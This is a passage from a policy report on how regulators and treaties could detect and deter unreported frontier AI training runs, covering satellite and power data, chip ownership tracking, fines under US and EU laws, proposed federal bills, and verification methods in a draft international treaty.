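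Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites. A data centre draws nearly constant power, unlike most offices and shops. At 10 megawatts this stands out to the utility, but the site could also be a paper mill, a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. A site drawing around 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An authority could look into each data centre above 10 megawatts, but it could hardly do that for all the smaller ones.

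Satellite images and electricity records are more useful together, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill. But an authority can buy satellite images of almost anywhere, while it can usually get electricity records only in its own country or with another government's help.

All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out undetected sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

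The amount of compute that fits below the floor also grows over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold 2.4 times as much computing capacity after three years, about enough for the 10^26 run in the table.

### What ownership records add

Sales and ownership records can reveal chips at sites of any size, since they don't depend on what the building looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. Judging by Epoch AI's other figures, these must be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The remaining 4.5 million belong to Chinese companies, smaller known companies and unknown owners.

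Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit is too high to help with any legal threshold, because a million H100-equivalents could complete about 40 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days.

Epoch AI estimates who owns chips rather than tracing individual chips to their owners. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from chip makers' revenue and divides it among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. For instance, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to split that half among them.

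Outside estimates of chip ownership are good enough to rank the big owners, but they can't reveal a missing training cluster. Epoch AI estimates Google's own TPU chips at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million difference is nearly 60 times what a 120-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

The data don't show where the chips are, and they leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. If all of those were H100s, they would be enough for four such runs at once.

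The total of 20.2 million is also out of date, since it only covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025.

A government could estimate purchases much better than Epoch AI if it required sellers to hand over their sales records, because it would not have to infer purchases from revenue. It would still need to learn about resales and rentals. For now, the public data are most useful for identifying which companies an authority should ask.

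### Which thresholds outside observation can support

By the table's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 120 days at a single site needs about 24 megawatts. That is more than twice the detection floor, so an authority with satellite images has a fair chance of knowing that the site exists, but the margin is thin. The most efficient current sites could do the same run on about 10 megawatts using 8-bit numbers. A 16-bit run that takes more than about 290 days needs fewer than 10,000 H100s. If outsiders can reliably spot only sites above 50 megawatts, they can count on spotting the site of a 16-bit run only if the run finishes within two months.

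Outside observation can therefore support the American states' threshold when a developer trains quickly in one place. Frontier companies in a hurry are the most likely to do that, and their sites are already the easiest to find.

Observation from outside can't support the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A 120-day run of that size needs about 2.4 megawatts with 16-bit numbers, or half that with 8-bit numbers, and the software missed sites of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Its detection floor lies somewhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the conclusion holds anywhere in that range. A 16-bit run would need more than 10 megawatts only if the developer finished it in less than a month. This assumes the developer uses one building and makes no effort to hide. Distributing the training across several sites would make detection even harder.

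Some proposals set limits that outsiders could check more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. A 120-day run of that size needs about 240 megawatts. Both proposals would also require licences for runs from 10^25 FLOP, a level at which outside observation is of little use.

Cluster thresholds can be compared with the floor in the same way. The revoked US executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, which is far above the floor. The ban that Miotti and colleagues propose starts at 10^19, almost exactly at the floor. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is hundreds of times below it. That limit fits the treaty's ban on training runs, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24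 FLOP, but an authority could not use satellites to enforce it.

An unreported run may take place even at a site that everyone can see. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 FLOP in under three days, and those days would look like any others in satellite images. Epoch AI says that it sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, even when it has a complete picture of the building. This matters most for intermediate actors, because they usually rent. A start-up that trains a 10^25 FLOP model in a small part of a 200-megawatt data centre hasn't hidden anything physical, and the authority may have known about the building for years.

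For runs like these, a regulator depends on records and people. A rented run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10 million to $20 million at current prices, and the cloud provider that bills for it usually has a business to protect. An actor who buys the hardware leaves traces with the seller, the installers and the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these traces also diminish as sites shrink, because a small facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Who has to keep records and whether employees can safely come forward therefore matter more than the quality of satellite images.

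## Which actors a domestic reporting duty can deter

Outsiders can't see most training runs, so a reporting rule relies heavily on developers choosing to file. They file partly because they fear getting caught. The standard account of deterrence, from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), is that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from obeying, after allowing for how likely and how severe the punishment is.

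### The deterrence condition

For a reporting rule, Becker's idea becomes a comparison of costs. An actor complies when

cost of complying < chance of detection × (fine + lost business) + cost of hiding

The cost of complying includes staff time, legal fees and, if the rule also restricts what a developer may do, whatever the developer gives up. Lost business measures the actor's exposure in dollars and covers customers, contracts, chip deliveries and investment. The cost of hiding is outside the brackets because the actor pays it whether or not anybody finds out.

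Suppose, for illustration, that the authority has a 25% chance of detecting a breach, the fine is $1 million and hiding costs nothing.

| Case | Cost of complying | Business at risk | Expected loss from not complying | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that must report a run | $1 million | $50 million | 25% of $51 million = $12.75 million | Yes |
| An actor with no business at risk that must report a run | $1 million | None | 25% of $1 million = $0.25 million | No |
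| The same firm, banned from a run worth $500 million | $500 million | $50 million | 25% of $51 million = $12.75 million | No |

A firm that would lose $51 million if caught not reporting would still report if the chance of detection were 2% instead of 25%, because 2% of that loss is slightly more than the $1 million cost of reporting. Better detection would do little to deter an actor with no business at risk, since even a certain fine of $1 million would only equal the cost of reporting. At a 25% chance of detection, deterring that actor would take a fine of more than $4 million, and the authority would have to be able to collect it.

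With the ban, the firm still expects to lose $12.75 million if it disobeys, but obeying now costs $500 million. Certain detection would raise the expected loss to only $51 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the firm would have to lose more than $2 billion if caught for obeying to be cheaper.

Deterrence depends on what the rule demands as well as on the actor. A company that reliably files reports might disobey a ban, so an overseer who makes a rule stricter has to recheck which tiers of actors it deters.

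In this calculation, "detection" has to mean that the authority finds the breach, proves it and enforces the penalty. An authority that notices half of all breaches and wins half of the resulting cases penalizes only 25% of breaches. Deterrence also depends on the odds the actor believes it faces, which may be far from the true ones.

Lost business is the least certain term, because customers may not care that a supplier failed to report. If the firm expects to lose only 5% of its $50 million, its expected loss falls to about $875,000 and it no longer has a financial reason to report. It would have one only if it expected to lose at least $3 million in business, or 6%. Most of the deterrent in the first case comes from customers and investors, whom the authority doesn't control.

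### What developers can lose under current laws

California's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A $1 million fine means very little to a frontier company. Renting the compute for a training run at either law's threshold costs roughly $175 million to $207 million, so the fine would add about half a per cent to that cost.

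New York also has a means of deterrence that doesn't depend on the size of the fine. Under the amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so failing to file one could put all of its business there at risk. That would bring the developer closer to the first case in the table, provided New York is willing to bar a popular product over a missing statement.

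Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, or an expected €75 million at a 25% chance of detection. That is more than enough to make notifying worthwhile. But at the same chance of detection, turnover would have to exceed about €67 billion for the fine alone to outweigh a training run worth €500 million.

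The €15 million alternative matters more for start-ups. A developer with no revenue would face an expected loss of up to €3.75 million at the same odds, so the EU act might deter some actors that could ignore an American state's fine. The threat only works if the developer has that much money where a European authority can collect it. These are also maximum fines, which a regulator is unlikely to impose for a first late notification.

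The US and EU rules also need to deter different actors. Few intermediate actors can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties under US state laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The American laws therefore mostly concern companies that have a lot to lose. Renting the compute for a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations costs around $20 million, which many intermediate actors could pay. Notifying the Commission also involves more than paperwork for them, because the developer of a model that counts as a systemic risk must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents.

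Complying with the state laws is fairly cheap for a frontier company. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), California requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and responds to safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

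Most of this was already normal at the largest companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies therefore have little reason to evade the duties that survived. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends these modest rules as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and mandated transparency still holds developers to their safety commitments. But a developer can make its commitments easier to keep by promising less.

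SB 53 is weak at detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group wants stricter federal law, so it has a reason to stress the gaps.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53, which it describes as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. But Ziosi and colleagues think California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two accounts differ on how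 good the design is, but neither suggests that California has a strong system of checks yet.

There is hardly any compliance record to test this against, because SB 53 is only eleven months old, the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the Commission has barely begun to enforce the EU act.

Even a clean record would be hard to interpret. A company that publishes a safety framework may have planned to publish one anyway, and a lack of known breaches could mean either that companies comply or that breaches go undetected. Incident reports would be a better test because they can embarrass the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a September letter that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If so, companies may be withholding the most damaging disclosures,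 although the letter doesn't identify any breach of SB 53.

Developers also don't know whether the state laws will last. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of them may be challenged or pre-empted (overridden by federal policy). A developer that expects a law to disappear soon has less reason to build a compliance department for it.

### Why developers might report without fearing a fine

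Since the state fines are so small, frontier companies that comply must have other reasons. Reputation is probably the main one. A company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments wants to look trustworthy, and many of its employees and investors care about that too. The formula already includes some of this as lost business, but executives may also dislike breaking the law even when no customer would leave.

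Concern for reputation motivates some disclosures better than others. Telling a regulator that a training run has passed 10^26 operations does a company no harm and may be good publicity. An incident report can do real damage, so the same concern gives the company a reason not to file one. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly points out that companies' voluntary transparency commitments extend only as far as the companies allow. Concern for reputation also has little effect on an actor nobody has heard of.

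People also obey rules because they think the authority has a right to make them. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed residents of Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that this sense of legitimacy predicted compliance better than fear of punishment did. Tyler studied individuals and everyday laws, so the finding may not carry over to companies with legal departments. It still suggests that developers will cooperate more with a rule if they think its threshold is sensible.

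At least one federal bill is meant to secure that cooperation in advance. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to consult developers and other experts when setting the reporting thresholds. Developers could use that consultation to argue for thresholds that exempt them.

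Some developers fail to report because they have never heard of the rule, and a higher fine won't change their behaviour. Frontier companies have lawyers who track new bills, so this mostly affects start-ups and developers based abroad.

A developer can also know the rule and not realise that it applies. Where a law counts cumulative compute, a start-up that adapts a large existing model may need to know how much compute was used to train that model, and developers often don't publish this. The hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can also give different answers when a run is close to a threshold.

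An overseer can reduce such mistakes with little effort by publishing a standard way to count, answering questions before a run starts and treating late but voluntary reports leniently. Cloud providers could remind customers whose orders are large enough that they may have to report. Clear notice also helps enforcement, because a developer that has received it can't easily plead ignorance later.

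### Three federal bills that would ask for more

By early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ a good deal in how much compliance would cost a developer.

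| Proposal | What the developer must accept | Who checks | Main cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Transparency and evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Paperwork and assessment fees |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Delay, and possibly refusal |
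| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government safety standards, tests before internal or external use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the company | Delay, possible refusal, liability and slower research |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. The bill began as part of a longer federal discussion draft, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. Under that bill, a company counted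 as a frontier developer once it began training such a model, so duties could apply before it had a finished model to report.

The July version also sorted developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, with heavier duties for the larger ones. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to large research spending would spare smaller innovators needless red tape. A spending test also helps an overseer because it covers a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss.

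The July bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, were much heavier than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports the same daily maximum in the earlier discussion draft. If a court treated an unreported 120-day run as one violation lasting 120 days, the fine could reach $120 million. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $30 million, enough to make complying with a $1 million duty worthwhile even for an actor with no business to lose. Like the European fine, the penalty would deter only actors with assets the authority could reach.

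Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would replace a duty to report with a duty to ask permission. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. If a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day, waiting 60 days for approval would cost the developer $300 million, assuming it never recovers those sales. That is 300 times the cost of the reporting duty in the examples.

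A licence for public release is still fairly easy to enforce, because customers and regulators can see what a company is selling. When detection is almost certain, the developer needs a little over $300 million at stake to prefer waiting. If the chance of detection were 25%, it would need $1.2 billion at stake.

Use of a model inside the company is much harder to police. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models along the lines of aircraft certification, puts non-compliance through unsanctioned deployment first among five major challenges and gives internal use as its example. A developer can benefit from an unapproved model by using it to write code or run experiments, without any customer seeing it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorise a training run before it starts and monitor it while it proceeds, and calls for better ways to track and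 detect compute use.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards closing that gap. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. In the formula, this raises both the chance of detection and the cost of complying. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

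But the costs could be very large. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could limit how much a company's models grow in capability, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. They think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A company that believed such research would put it years ahead of its rivals might value it at far more than $500 million. Whether or not they filed a report, developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and this liability gives them another reason to prevent harm.

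A company with $50 million of business would have a financial reason to disobey such a limit even if detection were nearly certain, because the run is worth $500 million. A frontier company with $5 billion at stake might have reason to obey, since at a 25% chance of detection it would expect to lose $1.25 billion. The strict bills thus have the best chance of working on the largest companies, their main targets. A smaller firm under the same limits would be much more likely to break them.

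The three proposals don't deter anyone yet, because they are all a long way from becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A stricter reporting duty for frontier companies could cover how they use all their compute, not only training runs above a threshold. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants companies to start "pacing", or delaying when AI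 systems reach a given level of capability, and sees these disclosures as the first step.

The proposal also covers the experiments before a final training run, which training thresholds mostly miss. Lifland argues that if a government delayed only the training runs, companies would keep improving their methods in the meantime. A rival could steal those unused methods before the government approved a run, and capabilities could jump once it did. Lifland reports only medium confidence in the overall case.

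Under the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company would first log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used, who started the job, and what code or data it ran. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then use AI systems and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Chips that are switched off or waiting for work would form a separate category.

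The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Outsiders could use the sample to judge whether the company labels projects honestly.

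In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't pacing, 66% of compute goes to improving capabilities, including a small part that serves customers and also feeds back into training. With pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

One objection is that a company could defeat the scheme by using unmonitored compute. An auditor may check every job in the company's records and still know nothing about chips that don't appear in them. Lifland accepts that companies could cheat this way but argues that the same problem applies to nearly every proposal for pacing. A government that wants to delay training runs, or to stop companies from using new models internally, also has to know that nobody is doing the forbidden work on chips it can't see. Auditors would therefore have to verify both that the visible chips do what the company reports and that there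 is no significant use of compute beyond them.

That reply shows that other schemes share the problem, but it doesn't solve it. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

A 6% error is easily small enough to tell whether a company has cut its capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. But it may be too large to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and if the error is a share of total compute, 6% of that is about 100,000. A 120-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 24,000, so four such runs could fit within the margin. The auditors would have to reduce the error to about 1.4% to rule out even one.

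The deterrence condition is also much easier to meet for disclosure than for a slowdown. To publish the figures, a frontier company must do some engineering work, pay auditors and reveal some of its strategy. It may soon have auditors anyway, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Moving nearly half of its compute away from capabilities research is a far greater sacrifice, so a company that willingly published honest figures before a slowdown might have reason to falsify them once one began.

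Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or to a regulation with penalties large enough to deter. SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation is weak protection against a false report about billions of dollars' worth of chips. Misleading investors has more serious consequences for a company and for the executives who sign its accounts.

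Even with heavier penalties, executives could still lie, staff could mislead their leadership, and a company could classify its work in its own favor without quite lying. But Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards who had to vouch for the figures would start checking them internally. A large company that wants to avoid a false filing can examine its own projects much more thoroughly than any outside auditor.

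## What a treaty can add for states that join

A domestic reporting duty applies only within the jurisdiction that imposes it. California can't fine a foreign ministry, and a wealthy individual who dislikes the European rules can train a model somewhere else. A treaty can address the first case by limiting what member governments do themselves, and the second by requiring them to police the companies and people on their territory. The second obligation is easier to enforce, because a government can use courts, tax records and police officers against a start-up, while nobody has comparable power over the government itself.

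### Obliging states to police private actors

The best-known model for the policing obligation is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had publicly admitted passing on nuclear technology. He had used a network of private suppliers in several countries. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures, so the duty covers all UN members whether or not they have joined any weapons treaty.

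An AI equivalent would oblige each state to adopt a reporting rule, find out who on its territory owns large groups of chips, and penalise developers who don't report. This would matter most for intermediate actors. A frontier company wants to sell everywhere, so it already has something to lose in most large markets. A smaller developer with no foreign customers can escape a rule by moving, unless the next country has the same rule.

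The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes such a duty. A member may not exceed the training limits or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. The draft's rules on forbidden research also cover work that crosses borders. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states must stop their part of it. That wording would suit distributed training well. The United States has turned such promises into domestic law before. It passed an act in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after joining the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

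The weakness of Resolution 1540 is that each state decides what counts as adequate control. A committee reads the states' reports but has no inspectors. Nearly all states have reported at least once, some more than a decade late, and a report can list laws that nobody enforces. The same could easily happen with AI. A country that hopes to attract data centres has a reason to check them lightly, and a small country may have no official who can tell a training run from a data centre's other work.

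*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes one way to give governments a stake in the result. A host government should usually notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the violation, that suggests the company acted alone. If it stays silent, the other members can suspect it of complicity. However, the government may be silent only because it didn't know.

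### Limiting what governments do themselves

Nuclear safeguards are the usual precedent for limits on states. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state keeps and declares accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with what they find on site. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything. The agency uses a set amount as its threshold, roughly what one bomb would require (8 kilograms of plutonium), much as an AI treaty would use a training threshold. Scher and colleagues put the system at more than 700 declared facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

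Accounts only help with material that a state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. An AI treaty would face this problem from the start, because finding hidden chips is the hardest part of verifying compliance.

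The NPT is also a poor guide in that it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from full safeguards. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China in this way would be nearly worthless, since they are the two states most able to break it. American and Soviet arms control is a closer match. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START I treaty of 1991, the two countries inspected each other's missile sites, and START I alone led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. But counting the chips in a data centre would not be enough, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next, whereas a missile has only one purpose.

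### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues combine both obligations in one system. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the decisions, and a technical body would run the registers and coordinate inspections.

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would have to locate every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small group of chips might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. To find undeclared chips, governments would go through sellers' records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and pay owners who come forward.

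The 120-day deadline looks too short even by the draft's own appendix. Under the appendix's schedule, governments would have the largest sites, those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, under monitoring on the first day, sites above 1,000 by day 10 and sites above 100 by day 100. They would have until the second year to cover groups of 16 to 100. Starting with the biggest sites makes sense because they hold most of the chips, but a member following this schedule could be in breach of the deadline for a long time without cheating.

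Smuggled chips complicate the declaration too. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, and would show American officials where they had ended up. The two governments would probably have to agree on some kind of amnesty first.

Each member would then submit a register giving the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. The member would announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. These rules would let inspectors compare a register with earlier versions. If a member listed 100,000 chips in March and 95,000 in June, with no approved transfers or certified destruction, it would have to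 explain the missing 5,000. Accounting for new chips would start at the factory.

To monitor what the chips at declared sites are doing, the technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. It could also repeat some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If the technical body still couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Before starting any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the member would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing.

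That goes far beyond a reporting rule, because a Chinese official could refuse permission for an American company's training run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but they work for the commission, not for a rival power.

The draft treaty relies on continuous monitoring because a large site can break the rules quickly. By its figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days, while 100 would need 117 days. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. By then the larger site could have finished several such runs. Inspections on request are more useful against small sites, because the run would still be under way when the inspectors arrived.

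Those requests are for challenge inspections, which cover suspected undeclared sites. A member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the team. The draft also offers whistleblowers protection from retaliation and asylum abroad for themselves and their families.

The draft's weak point is that a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a stronger right to inspect may not lead to more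 inspections.

Enforcement has the same gap. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions, and as a last resort the draft permits members to use force. These measures could work against an ordinary member, but the Council could never find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. The draft therefore lets the two countries run independent verification efforts and gives them everything the technical body learns. In practice they would jointly supervise the other members, and each would have to judge for itself whether the other was complying.

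### Six ways to check, and what survives when compute is spread out

A treaty mainly adds access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. A state can use five of them, including satellite images and customs records, without anybody's consent. Three need the suspected state to let inspectors in, and two need agreed rules about how manufacturers build chips. An overseer without a treaty therefore has about half of these methods, and most of those can't show what a known data centre is doing.

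According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must establish that declared work happened as the member described it, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large undeclared groups of chips exist. A member that wants to cheat will pick whichever check is easiest to get past, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle establish all four points on its own. It focuses on work that uses thousands of chips for months, wherever the chips are, as long as one entity controls them.

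| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | If a run is spread over smaller AI data centres | If it is spread over thousands of consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they have computed | Present chips are probably not secure enough | Could work if every chip has the features | Fails |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Could work at sites inspectors know about | Fails |
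| Analog sensors | Meters show whether declared jobs account for the power used, and trusted computers repeat samples of the work | Wide margins of error | Could work at sites inspectors know about | Fails |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could work | May work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Could work | May work |
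| National intelligence | States collect evidence for themselves | Other states can't easily check it | Could work | May work |

The three technical layers cover only AI chips, so they do not apply to a network of home computers. For runs on smaller data centres, the taps and sensors work only if someone has found the site and installed them. Baker and colleagues would fill that gap by checking the chips' chain of custody, following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Like sales records, this works for small sites too. They treat satellite images and searches for suspicious buildings only as supplements.

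The three layers that rely on people hold up best. A run on many sites needs more technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Even conventional models have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who maintain the buildings. Paying whistleblowers can also help. Wasil and colleagues cite three who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and American regulators later awarded the three a total of $83 million.

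But a government can vet its staff, keep the group small and watch it closely, all to a much greater degree than a bank can. And as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know. The layers that work best against distributed training may therefore weaken just as the technical ones become ready.

The technical layers are not ready yet. Baker and colleagues expect people to find ways around them until research makes substantial progress. Better chips would not fix the ones already installed, and replacing about 4 million chips, roughly the number of data centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

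Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips over looking for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. They expect a state that breaks a ban on large runs to do so covertly, perhaps by distributing the work, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. If spreading out a run wasted a fifth of the compute, the state would need a quarter more chips to finish on time. A company might mind the extra expense, but a government that thought its security was at stake probably wouldn't.

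One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, which takes little traffic, but could not easily be added to a larger training run. Training methods that need less communication make it harder to set a safe limit. They also point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, though it is difficult to get states to grant that access.

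### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

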